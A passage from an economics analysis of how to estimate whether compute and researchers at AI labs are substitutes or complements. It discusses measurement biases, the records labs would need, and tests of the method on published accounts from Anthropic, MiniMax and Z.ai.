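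The best sign of rationing is the terms a lab will accept to get more compute. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a competitor, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium. In its own filing, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it compute but also build AI products, could put their own needs first. The price of a lab's newest short-term contracts, where an analyst can find it, is a better guide to the shadow price than the average price the lab pays, but it still understates the shadow price if the lab can't get all the compute it wants at that price.

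### Scarce researchers

Hiring a researcher can also cost a lab more than the researcher's salary. Suppose a lab has 700 researchers who each earn $1 million, and it has to raise pay by 0.5% to attract 1% more people. If it pays everyone the same, hiring seven more researchers costs about $7 million in salaries for the new hires, plus $3.5 million to give the existing 700 a raise of $5,000 each. Each new researcher therefore costs the lab about $1.5 million, roughly $500,000 more than their salary.

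In general, if 1% higher pay attracts ε% more researchers, then:

marginal cost of a researcher = w × (1 + 1/ε)

In the example, ε is 2, so the marginal cost is 1.5 times the wage. This makes m larger than 1, and the lab employs fewer researchers than it would if it could hire any number at the going wage. The factor cancels as long as ε stays the same.

The elasticity of researcher supply to a lab, ε, may not have stayed constant, because a few labs have been competing for a small pool of experienced people. If ε fell from 4 to 1, the marginal cost of hiring a researcher would rise from 1.25 to 2 times the wage. If wages also doubled relative to the price of compute, the measured elasticity of substitution, σ, would be about 1.7 times the true one, so a true σ of 0.7 would be measured as 1.17. A growing shortage of researchers can therefore make compute look like a better substitute for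 them than it is.

A lab can offer new hires more without giving everyone a raise. In 2025, for example, Meta made very large offers to a few top researchers. If new hires earn more than existing staff who do the same work, average pay understates the cost of hiring, and the existing staff may ask for more once they find out. An analyst can check for this by comparing recent offers with average pay at the same grade, and by looking for retention bonuses after a rival has tried to recruit the lab's staff.

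Pay recorded in company accounts is an even rougher guide to the cost of a new hire. Anthropic's recorded staff costs fell slightly in the third quarter of 2026 partly because some earlier option awards had fully vested, which is unrelated to the cost of hiring another researcher.

### Better researchers

Average pay also rises when a lab hires better people. Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as equally good, which they list as one of their simplifications.

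Suppose a lab replaces its researchers with half as many who are twice as good and earn twice as much. It gets the same work for the same money, so the true price of research labour hasn't changed. But pay per head and compute per head have both doubled, so the formula gives a σ of 1.

If the price of compute is also falling, the result is a weighted average:

measured σ = s × true σ + (1 − s) × 1

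Here s is the fraction of the measured rise in ln(w/r) that reflects a real change in price. Suppose the price of compute halves while better hiring doubles average pay, so that s is one half. A true σ of 0.5 would be measured as 0.75, and a true σ of 2 as 1.5. The error moves the estimate toward 1 but never makes complements look like substitutes, or the reverse, as long as pay rises in proportion to quality and s is positive. If pay for star researchers rises faster than their contribution to research, the excess is a real price increase and counts toward s.

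This problem shows up as average pay rising faster than pay for a given grade and level of experience. Whitfill and Wu's series for OpenAI could contain a break of this kind, because it uses average staff costs through 2018 and pay at a single grade after that.

### Growth that looks like substitution

A lab's size could easily affect the mix of inputs it wants, but the CES function assumes that it doesn't. A small lab might mostly adapt models that others have trained, while a large one runs enough experiments to need its own cluster. If larger research programmes need proportionally more compute, a growing lab will use more compute per researcher even when prices stay the same.

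Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, found that as French firms' output grew, their demand for information technology rose relative to their demand for other inputs. Cheaper IT could therefore change a firm's mix of inputs both by leading it to substitute IT for other inputs and by changing its returns to scale.

To allow for this at an AI lab, add the size of the research programme to the regression:

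ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + η ln(B/P)

B is total spending on researchers and experiment compute, and P is a price index for the two, so B/P measures how much research the budget buys. The coefficient η (eta) is positive if larger programmes need proportionally more compute, and zero if size makes no difference.

Suppose σ and η are both 0.5, the price of compute halves, and the research programme quadruples in size. Compute per researcher rises 1.4-fold because of the price and another twofold because of the growth, or 2.8-fold in total. An analyst who ignored size would attribute the whole increase to the price and estimate σ at 1.5. The labs in Whitfill and Wu's data grew enormously while compute got cheaper, so even a small η could have inflated their σ estimate of 2.58 for calculations.

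If adding the budget leaves the estimate of σ unchanged and gives an η close to zero, scale is probably not the explanation. But the check needs a good price index to convert the budget B into real terms. When compute makes up 59% of spending, halving its price lets the same budget buy roughly 50% more research. A regression that used B alone would miss that growth and attribute its effect to prices, which in the example would give a σ of about 0.8 instead of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing index suits AI research, because the price of compute falls rapidly while wages do not. An analyst would have to build one from the same wages and chip prices used in the rest of the estimate.

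The check has two further weaknesses with data like Whitfill and Wu's. The budget is calculated from K and L, so any error in either appears on both sides of the equation. Labs with bigger budgets also train bigger models, so with 27 observations it is hard to tell whether a lab needs more compute because it is large or because each frontier experiment has grown. Comparing teams of different sizes within one lab would be more convincing, since they face the same prices in the same year and work with the same frontier models.

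## The price and quantity data the inference needs

An analyst needs two of three ratios to estimate σ. The definition of spending connects them:

wL/rK = (w/r) ÷ (K/L)

The ratio of researcher spending to compute spending equals the relative price of researchers divided by the amount of compute per researcher. Estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, from spending shares therefore also requires data on either relative prices or quantities. For example, if the researcher share of spending falls from 41% to 35%, σ is 1.38 if the relative price of researchers doubled and 0.62 if it halved.

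Spending on compute and the quantity of compute are easy to confuse when both are growing quickly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses OpenAI's spending to estimate that its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year. If compute also became 30% cheaper each year, the quantity grew about 5.2-fold a year. Using spending in place of quantity would make an estimate of σ too low by exactly 1 if researchers' pay was flat, because each 1% fall in the price of compute would lower its measured growth by one percentage point.

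A rough idea of the shares isn't enough either. The same article gives a guess of 59% to 75% for compute's share of what labs spend on researchers and compute. Suppose the share was 59% at one lab, and the price of compute then halved. σ is 1 if the share stayed at 59%, but about 2.1 if it rose to 75%.

### What a lab would have to record

The table lists the records behind a sound estimate.

| Record | Why the analyst needs it | What goes wrong without it |
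|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute, by chip type and month | To measure K | A large final training run or a year of strong sales looks like a switch from researchers to compute |
| Price of an extra unit of compute | To measure the price the lab acts on | The average price can move much more or much less than this one |
| Hours worked by research staff | To measure L | Hiring sales staff looks like hiring researchers |
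| Full pay, with shares valued the same way every year | To measure w | A rising share price looks like a rising cost of hiring |
| Compute used by AI research agents | To separate machine labour from experiments | Machine labour looks like extra experiments |
| Compute in the largest training run | To price a frontier experiment | The reading can switch between substitutes and complements |
| Dates and terms of compute contracts | To match quantities to the prices at which the lab chose them | A lab that is locked in looks like one that can't substitute |

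The compute record has to include chips that the lab owns. As Denain and Wu point out, Z.ai's disclosed R&D compute covers fees to outside suppliers but not the company's own hardware. If a lab moved its experiments from rented chips to its own, a figure like this would fall and the researcher share would seem to rise. The remedy is to charge each owned chip a rent:

yearly rent = purchase price × (interest rate + rate at which the chip loses value) + running costs

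For example, a $30,000 chip might lose 30% of its value in a year, with interest at 10% and $3,000 a year in running costs. Its rent would be $15,000 a year, or about $1.71 an hour. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for rented chips.

Hours are better than headcounts because labs grow fast. A lab that grows steadily from 100 to 200 researchers over a year gets about 150 researcher-years of work, so its December headcount overstates research time by a third. This error cancels if the lab grows equally fast every year, but not if hiring speeds up or stops.

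Shares in the company can make up most of a researcher's pay, and their value changes after the lab awards them. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 in salary and $700,000 a year in shares, valued on the day of the award. If the share price triples, the same package is worth $2.4 million. But the lab can still hire a new researcher for the same salary and $700,000 of shares at the new price, so hiring hasn't become 2.4 times as expensive.

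An analyst who values stock awards at their award-date price in one year and at the current price in a later year could conclude that compute and researchers are complements when they are substitutes. If the price of compute halved between those years and the true σ was 1.5, this error would give an estimate of 0.66. Using the award-date price in every year avoids the error.

### Compute used by AI agents

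AI research agents, which carry out research tasks over many steps with little supervision, are hard to account for because they run on the same chips as experiments but do work that researchers would otherwise do. When an agent writes the code for a training run and launches it, the compute used to write the code counts as labour, and the training run counts as an experiment.

Inference compute includes more than the compute that replaces researchers, because researchers also run finished models to test them or to generate training data. A more workable rule is to count compute as replacing researchers when a person would otherwise have done the task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models only the compute that replaces human thinking and leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to later work.

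Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend on agent compute. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a new model family, reports that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold over six months, but it doesn't report the share itself. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could have ended at almost any level.

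That uncertainty can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a lab's accounts show $700 million for researchers and $1 billion for research compute in two successive years, while the price of compute halves. The spending ratio hasn't changed, so σ seems to be 1. But suppose agents' share of that compute also rose 100-fold. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, spending on experiments fell to $900 million, and σ is 0.85. If it rose from 0.5% to 50%, spending on experiments fell to $500 million, and σ is about zero.

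Counting tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, doesn't solve the problem. Token use by OpenAI's agents grew about 22-fold over the same six months, while coding inference's share of research compute grew 100-fold. The gap may exist because larger models used more compute per token, or because the two figures cover different teams.

The analyst also has to decide where to count the cost of the agents. If the estimate of researchers' productivity, A_L, includes what they get done with agents, the cost of the agents' compute should be added to the researchers' pay. Otherwise, assisted research would look cheaper than it is. For a lab with 700 researchers who cost $1 million each, $100 million of agent compute raises the cost of a researcher's time by 14%.

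### A price index across chip generations

Labs replace their chips every few years, and newer chips do more work per hour. The usual way to compare them is by the price of a calculation:

price per calculation = price per chip-hour ÷ (peak calculations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for most of the training on Nvidia's H800. At $2 an hour per chip, a billion billion calculations would cost $3.74 at the low end of that range and $1.61 at the high end.

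Peak speed is also an imperfect guide to what a chip can do. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, but slower memory and slower connections to other chips. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers, and Denain and Wu used a figure about 50% higher for a model trained with lower-precision numbers.

A lab can avoid these problems by pricing its own work:

1. Choose a fixed set of experiments that is typical of the lab's research, and freeze the code.
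2. Run the set on each type of chip and record how many hours it takes.
3. Each month, multiply those hours by the price of an extra hour on that chip.
4. Average across chip types, weighting each by the share of the lab's experimental work that it does.
5. When the set becomes outdated, run the old and new sets in the same month and join the two series there.

The code has to stay the same because A_K, the productivity of compute, already includes better software. If new code made the experiments cheaper, the analyst would count the improvement twice.

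Suppose an old chip rents for $2.00 an hour in year 1, $1.50 in year 2 and $1.20 in year 3. A new chip that does three times as much work per hour arrives in year 2 at $3.00 and falls to $2.40 in year 3. The lab spends half its compute budget on the new chip in year 2 and 80% in year 3, so the new chip does 60% of the work in year 2 and 86% in year 3. The last column shows the σ an analyst would infer if pay stayed the same and the spending ratio fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

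| Price measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of a chip-hour | 100 | 100 | 100 | none fits |
| Price changes for the same chip, linked year to year | 100 | 75 | 60 | 1.66 |
| Cost of the fixed set of experiments | 100 | 60 | 43 | 1.40 |

Both chips get cheaper, but the average price of a chip-hour doesn't change because the lab is moving to the more expensive one. Tracking each chip's price separately captures the price cuts but misses the gain from switching to a chip that does more work per dollar. Only the cost of running the fixed set of experiments reflects both.

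Labs already convert work on various chips into hours on an older one. OpenAI, for example, reported spending about 700,000 "A100e GPU hours" on automated safety tests of GPT‑5.6. The analyst turns an index for ordinary compute into one for frontier experiments by multiplying it by the growth in the size of the lab's largest training run. This assumes that researchers have not become better at extrapolating from small experiments.

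### Division bias

When analysts lack a price, they often estimate it by dividing spending by quantity, so any error in the quantity also distorts the price. Suppose a lab's compute spending is known exactly, but the analyst's figure for the quantity of compute, K, is 20% too high. Compute per researcher will look 20% too high. The price of compute will look too low by the same factor, so the relative price of researchers will also look 20% too high.

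In the regression, both variables are wrong by the same proportion, just as they would be if σ were 1. Random errors of this kind therefore pull the estimate towards 1:

estimated σ = (V × true σ + U) ÷ (V + U)

V is the variance of the true log relative price, and U is the variance of the errors. This is called division bias, and it also arises when an analyst divides spending by a guessed price to get a quantity, or divides staff costs by headcount to get average pay. Whitfill and Wu calculated pay this way for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, so random errors in those headcounts would pull their estimates towards 1.

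Errors have different effects if the price and the quantity come from separate sources. The table covers the case where the errors vary as much as the true relative price.

| Source of error | Estimate if true σ is 0.5 | Estimate if true σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity, price from a separate source | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Wrong price, quantity from a separate source | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Price calculated from a wrong quantity | 0.75 | 1.5 |

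Division bias never moves an estimate past 1, so by itself it can't make complements look like substitutes. An independent error in the price pulls the estimate towards zero, so it can push the estimate for substitutes below 1 and make them look like complements.

The direction of the bias also depends on how the analyst sets up the regression. Regressing prices on quantities estimates 1/σ, and noise in the quantities shrinks that estimate, which makes σ look too large. Measurement error can have a big effect in practice. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues found in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable Than Commonly Thought* that published estimates of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers averaged 1.9. After they corrected for measurement error and selective publication, the US evidence pointed to a value between 0.6 and 0.9, which would make the two groups complements.

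A lab can avoid division bias by taking quantities from the logs of its chip clusters and prices from recent contracts. An outsider with two independent but imperfect price series can use one as an instrument for the other, because their random errors are uncorrelated.

### How much data is enough

Even perfect records give an imprecise estimate if there are too few of them. The standard error of σ is roughly:

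standard error = residual spread ÷ (spread of log relative price × √n)

The residual spread is the standard deviation of what the regression does not explain, and n is the number of independent observations. The spread of the relative price is what remains after accounting for lab constants and any other controls.

With a residual spread of 0.3 and a price spread of 0.2, 27 observations give a standard error of about 0.29. An estimate of 0.7 for σ would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.3, so compute and researchers could be either complements or substitutes. Distinguishing a σ of 0.7 or 1.3 from 1 requires a standard error of about 0.15, half the gap, which takes about 100 observations. Distinguishing 0.9 or 1.1 from 1 would take about 900.

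Larger price changes reduce the number of observations needed:

| Spread of log relative price | Standard error with 27 observations | Observations for a standard error of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 4 |

A decade in which compute becomes 30% cheaper each year gives a spread of about 1.0, which seems more than sufficient, but most of that spread is a steady trend that is hard to separate from other trends over the same decade. Algorithms improved, labs grew and their largest models got bigger. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* identifies a similar problem in estimates of the returns to research, because research effort and compute grew together. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that growth in training compute explains much of the variation in their data.

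Removing a time trend from the regression guards against this, but it also removes most of the useful price changes. If the spread of those changes falls from 1.0 to 0.2, the standard error becomes five times as large, and the analyst needs 25 times as many observations for the same precision. Adding a separate constant for each year can remove even more of them, because labs that rent similar chips in the same market may face nearly the same price.

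The formula also assumes that each observation adds new information, but a lab's budget this year is similar to last year's. If both the relative price and the residual have a correlation of 0.7 from one year to the next, 27 observations provide only about as much information as nine independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.29 to about 0.5. Monthly records help to date price changes, but they don't provide twelve times as much evidence. Whitfill and Wu allowed for correlation within each lab, but the usual correction is unreliable with only four labs.

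### Finding price changes that reveal σ

The simplest design is a panel, which follows several labs over several years. Even with a separate constant for each lab, the estimate depends on the shared trend in chip prices.

Using an instrument such as local wages makes the estimate less precise, because the standard error is divided by the correlation between the instrument and the relative price. If that correlation is 0.3, the analyst needs about 11 times as many observations to get the same precision as without the instrument.

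Local wages may have followed the trend anyway. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of calculations, the F-statistic, a standard measure of an instrument's strength, was 125. It fell to 9.9 when they added training compute to the regression, probably because local wages, the relative price and training compute all rose steadily over the decade. If so, much of the instrument's apparent strength came from the trend it was meant to avoid.

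A sudden change in the price of compute that affects some labs more than others gives a better comparison. For two labs, A and B:

σ = [change in ln(K/L) at A − change at B] ÷ [change in ln(w/r) at A − change at B]

For example, suppose the price of compute falls by 30% at lab A and 10% at lab B, while pay stays the same at both. Compute per researcher rises by 40% at A and 15% at B. Comparing the two labs gives a σ of about 0.78. Anything that affects both labs equally, such as a better algorithm they both adopt, cancels out.

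Contract dates could help an analyst find such cases. When chip rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, a lab whose contract was up for renewal had to pay the new price, while a lab with an option to buy more at an old price did not. A lab with a fixed price only on its existing chips still has to pay the market price for extra ones, so it has the same marginal cost as everyone else. The analyst also has to check that the lab's own demand didn't cause the price change, and allow time for the lab to adjust.

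Experiments inside a lab could remove more of the guesswork. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise both labour and compute, but they say this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run randomised trials. These designs require measuring research progress, which is what makes direct tests so hard.

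A lab would not need to measure progress if it randomised prices instead of quantities. Each team would get a budget of credits to spend on chip-hours and engineer time. A lottery would decide which half of the teams paid twice as many credits for a chip-hour. σ would then be the difference between the two groups in the log ratio of chip-hours to engineer time, divided by ln(2).

The standard error would be about 0.10 with 300 teams (about as many as the projects OpenAI's chief research officer ranks) and a residual spread of 0.6. That is small enough to distinguish 0.7 from 1.3, even though the teams differ a lot.

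The answer would apply to a team over a few months, though, and σ for the whole lab is probably higher, because the lab can move money to projects that use more of the cheaper input as well as change how each project is run. Teams might also trade credits or share results, which would make the comparison between them less reliable. And a lab is unlikely to choose by lottery who runs its largest experiments, where a shortage of compute may matter most.

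### What estimates for capital and labour reveal about method

Economists have estimated σ between capital and labour for more than sixty years, so there is good evidence on how much their methods affect the estimates. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9 when each study counted equally. It fell to 0.5 after they corrected for publication bias, and to 0.3 when they also favoured comparisons between industries over comparisons between countries, and favoured methods that use the price of capital.

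Publication bias arises here because σ can't be negative. Researchers who get a negative estimate know something is wrong, so they tend to try again or leave it out. Those who get an estimate that is too high by chance get no such warning. Gechert and colleagues estimated that positive results were six times as likely as negative ones to appear in print. Estimates just high enough to be consistent with a σ of 1, a popular assumption in economic models, also appeared more often than estimates just too low to be consistent with it.

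The same filter could easily distort a small literature on AI labs. If the true σ is 0.2 and each study has a standard error of 0.29, about a quarter of the estimates will be negative. Discarding them would raise the average estimate from 0.2 to 0.32. Whitfill and Wu were therefore right to publish their estimate of −0.10, even though the true value can't be negative.

Gechert and colleagues also measured how each choice of method affected the results, holding other features of the studies constant. These are some of the larger effects:

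| Choice of method | Effect on estimated σ |
|---|---|
| Estimating a short-run response | −0.38 |
| Normalising the production function | −0.28 |
| Comparing industries instead of countries | −0.19 |
| Using changes instead of levels | −0.11 |
| Using panel data instead of a single time series | +0.16 |
| Using a linear approximation to the production function | +0.24 |
| Using wages without the price of capital | +0.28 |

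Two or three of these choices together could move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other. The effect of using wages alone matters especially for outsiders, who can find salaries on job sites much more easily than the prices in a lab's compute contracts. Regressing the ratio of inputs on their relative price, as Whitfill and Wu did, gave roughly the same results as using the price of capital alone.

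Like the 0.7 for US factories, the 0.3 doesn't carry over to AI labs, and it is also uncertain in its own field. When Gechert and colleagues applied a fuller set of preferences about method, they again got 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.60. They found that assumptions about technical change made little systematic difference, but that is little reassurance for AI labs, where productivity can change far more in a year than in most industries.

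### The smallest useful disclosure

A lab could make the inference possible without revealing its budget, headcount or number of chips. σ depends only on changes, so most of the figures can be indices that start at 100. Each year the lab would publish:

- **Spending ratio:** research pay divided by spending on experiment compute, as an index.
- **Relative price:** full pay at a fixed grade divided by the price of an extra unit of compute, as an index.
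- **Largest training run:** the compute it used, as an index.
- **Agent compute:** its cost as a percentage of research pay.

A short note would explain what counts as an experiment, how the lab values shares and when its main compute contracts began.

In the earlier example where the price of a calculation halved and final training runs grew eightfold, the first three indices would be 71, 200 and 800. Without the third, a reader could work out the σ of 1.49 for calculations but not the 0.76 for frontier experiments. A lab that considers its latest run too sensitive to disclose could publish all four figures two years late without harming the estimate.

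Cunningham and colleagues instead ask labs for their total R&D spending and a matching price index. Subtracting price growth from spending growth gives the growth in research effort, which would help check whether larger labs need proportionally more compute. But total spending doesn't show how a lab divides its money, so it can't replace the spending ratio.

If five labs published these figures for five years, they would provide 25 observations. That would be enough to distinguish a σ of 0.7 from a σ of 1.3 if the observations were independent and the log relative price had a spread of 0.4 after removing trends. If the labs' prices moved closely together, distinguishing them would take many more years of data, and a single randomised price experiment inside one lab would probably be more informative.

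## Testing the inference on published accounts

Unlike most AI labs, Anthropic has published its personnel and compute costs for the same periods. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public, covers costs through the end of June. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, added the third quarter.

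| Period | Personnel | Compute and infrastructure | Personnel share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $0.54 billion | $2.33 billion | 19% |
| First half of 2026 | $3.15 billion | $8.95 billion | 26% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | $9.86 billion | 15% |

The first personnel figure, about $538 million for the first half of 2025, is derived from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which reports that personnel costs rose 486% in a year to $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. The third-quarter figures come from Kabir's *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026) and Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

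The personnel share was probably falling before the third quarter. Revenue in the second quarter was $11.555 billion, or 2.08 times compute costs according to Sacra, so compute cost about $5.56 billion. That leaves $3.39 billion in compute costs for the first quarter. Personnel costs fell only slightly between the second and third quarters, so they were probably around $1.75 billion in the second and $1.4 billion in the first. On these figures, the personnel share was about 29% in the first quarter, 24% in the second and 15% in the third.

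### Which price changes would fit

Suppose for now that all of Anthropic's staff are researchers and all of its compute goes to experiments. If compute had become steadily cheaper relative to pay, the rise from 19% to 26% would point to complements and the fall to 15% would point to substitutes. A single σ can explain both only if the price of compute changed direction.

The spending ratio rose from 0.230 to 0.352 and then fell to 0.172. The table shows how the price of compute relative to pay would have had to change to produce these ratios under each value of σ.

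| σ | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | First half of 2026 to third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% cheaper | 2.0 times as expensive |
| 0.5 | 57% cheaper | 4.2 times as expensive |
| 1 | no price change fits | no price change fits |
| 2 | 53% more expensive | 51% cheaper |
| 3 | 24% more expensive | 30% cheaper |

If researchers and compute are complements, compute became cheaper and then at least twice as expensive. If they are substitutes, compute became more expensive and then cheaper within a few months.

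### What compute cost in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of their hardware, according to Epoch AI, so the relevant prices are rental prices. Published figures for 2025 are rough. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for MiniMax and Z.ai, and the price could have halved within that range.

There are signs that compute became scarcer in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of compute to produce them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill, on more expensive compute bought under short-term commitments.

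The price of a calculation could have fallen between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 even if chip rents rose, because newer chips do more work per hour. But a σ of 2 would require that price to have halved between the spring and summer of 2026, which seems much less plausible.

### If compute became dearer in the third quarter

Suppose an extra unit of compute cost the multi-year price in the second quarter and the short-term price in the third, and that the short-term price was twice as high. The price of researchers relative to compute then halved. The spending ratio fell from about 0.315 to 0.172, so:

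σ = 1 − ln(0.172/0.315) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.13

On this reading, researchers and compute are strong complements. Compute became more expensive, and the company kept buying it because its staff couldn't do the same work without it. An analyst who assumed that compute was still getting cheaper would have taken the same fall in the personnel share as evidence that the two are substitutes. If the price of compute had fallen 10%, for example, the formula would give a σ of 6.7.

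The direction of this result is more reliable than the number. If the short-term price was three times the multi-year price, σ would be 0.45. If it was only 50% higher, σ would be −0.49. σ can't be negative, so in that case something besides the price must have pushed the personnel share down.

Anthropic's filing also compares the prices of two kinds of contract, not prices at two dates. If Anthropic was already buying short-term compute in the second quarter, an extra unit may have been just as expensive then. A little evidence of a change over time comes from the newsletter Analytics Drift, which reports, based on a SpaceX filing, that Anthropic paid a reduced rate for SpaceX's compute in May and June 2026 and $1.25 billion a month afterwards. But Anthropic was still moving onto the system in May and June, so it may have paid less because it had fewer chips.

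Even a correct σ for one quarter would be a short-run value. Anthropic couldn't have reorganised its research within three months, and *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had signed up for $518 billion of compute that it largely can't cancel.

The higher price of short-term compute doesn't explain the whole fall in the personnel share either. If short-term compute cost twice as much as multi-year compute, Anthropic's third-quarter compute would have cost about $7.4 billion at multi-year prices. The personnel share would then have been 19%, still below the second quarter's 24%. The rest of the fall came from buying more compute.

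### Stock pay and the earlier rise

Much of the rise from 19% to 26% comes from how companies record pay in shares, so it is weaker evidence for complements than it first appears. Stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and cash pay by $510 million, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic linked both increases to hiring, but hiring can't fully explain them. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026. If it grew at a steady rate, its average headcount rose about 2.7-fold between the two half-years, from roughly 1,200 to 3,200, while personnel costs rose 5.9-fold.

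The recorded cost per employee therefore more than doubled, from about $0.9 million a year to $1.95 million, then fell to about $1.45 million in the third quarter. The cost of hiring a researcher almost certainly didn't fall by a quarter over the summer. The expense for one period mixes awards made at different times, and Sacra reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026.

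How an analyst treats this pay can change the answer completely. Suppose compute became 30% cheaper between the two first halves.

| Measure of pay | Method | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be flat | Change in the spending ratio | −0.19 |
| Recorded cost per employee | Either method | 0.63 |
| Assumed to be flat | Change in compute per employee | 2.0 |

The first row is impossible because the analyst assumes that pay was flat but uses a spending ratio in which pay per employee more than doubled. The second row is consistent, but it treats the whole increase in recorded pay as a higher price of labour. The third row counts people instead of using recorded pay, and it would be the best of the three if pay for a given job had been flat. If that pay had risen by 20%, the σ in the third row would be 1.3.

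Even without stock pay, it is unclear whether the personnel share of spending rose or fell. Other personnel costs rose by about $0.71 billion between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Their share fell if they were more than $252 million in the first half of 2025, or about $420,000 a year per employee, and rose if they were less. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) reports stock-based pay of $1.07 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves about $0.63 billion for other personnel costs, or roughly $540,000 a year per employee. If these costs were similar per employee in 2025, the share excluding stock pay fell slightly while the full share rose.

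The fall in the personnel share also depends on what counts as pay. In the third quarter Anthropic recorded $1.96 billion of charitable contributions, mostly or entirely to match donations by employees. The $1.7 billion for personnel doesn't include these contributions. Counting them as a staff benefit would raise the personnel share for the quarter from 15% to 27%, and the fall would disappear. It seems better to leave them out, because a promise to match donations from existing staff is a poor guide to the cost of hiring another researcher.

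### Taking out customers and other staff

The bigger problem is that Anthropic's compute costs include the cost of serving customers. Based on reporting by The Information, Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute, including final training runs, and $2.7 billion on serving customers. The $6.8 billion total fits the later filing well. Anthropic's compute cost $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025, which would leave $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, between the $2.0 billion of the third quarter and the $3.4 billion of early 2026.

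Staff and all other costs came to about $2.9 billion in 2025. Staff therefore accounted for at most 41% of spending on staff and R&D compute, and at least 21% if personnel costs were no lower in the second half of the year than in the first. Both limits are higher than the 19% in the raw accounts because they exclude the compute used by customers.

There is no comparable split of compute between research and customers for 2026. The 2025 split can't simply be carried forward, because serving customers cost about 60% of revenue that year, while all of Anthropic's compute cost only 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The table shows the personnel share of spending on personnel and R&D compute if serving customers cost 20%, 30% or 40% of revenue.

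| Cost of serving customers, as a share of revenue | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 21% |
| 30% | 44% | 26% |
| 40% | 56% | 36% |

The personnel share still fell steeply if the cost of serving customers stayed at a constant share of revenue, but that cost probably rose faster than revenue. Some of the expensive short-term compute may well have served customers' requests, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If the cost rose from 30% to 40% of revenue, the personnel share fell by only eight percentage points, from 44% to 36%, and if the cost rose to 45%, the personnel share did not fall.

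Such a large rise is plausible. If short-term compute cost twice as much as multi-year compute, the average price of Anthropic's compute rose by about a third in the third quarter, assuming it had bought none on short terms before. That alone would raise the cost of serving customers from 30% of revenue to 40%. On the same assumption, Anthropic used about 33% more compute than in the second quarter, while its revenue grew by 47%. Customers could easily have used all the extra compute. If they did, the fall in the personnel share is not evidence about research.

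Personnel costs have the opposite problem, because they include sales, legal and support staff. This wouldn't affect σ if their share stayed constant, but Anthropic's customer business grew enormously over this period. If researchers' share of personnel costs fell from 70% in the first half of 2025 to 50% a year later, most of the rise in the spending ratio would come from hiring other staff. With flat pay and compute 30% cheaper, σ would then be 0.75 instead of −0.19. If researchers' share had fallen to 45%, σ would be 1.05. Outsiders have to guess this share, and a difference of five percentage points could change the result from complements to substitutes.

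A longer history would help only if it included these splits. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, puts the company's compute spending at $433 million in 2023. Spending rose 16-fold in two years, to about $6.8 billion in 2025. Personnel costs for the same years would give two more changes in the spending ratio, but much of the growth in compute came from selling a product that hardly existed in 2023.

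### MiniMax and Z.ai

Anthropic's totals don't separate compute for R&D from compute for customers, but the figures Epoch AI took from MiniMax's and Z.ai's share-offering documents do.

| | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| R&D compute | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for customers | $38 million | $9 million |
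| Staff share, with all compute | 21% | 27% |
| Staff share, with R&D compute only | 25% | 28% |
| Staff share, without final training runs | about 30% | about 31% |

The last row subtracts spending on final training runs, using the rates Denain and Wu estimated, and this removes most of the gap between the two companies. MiniMax has more customers relative to its research budget and spent a larger share of that budget on final runs.

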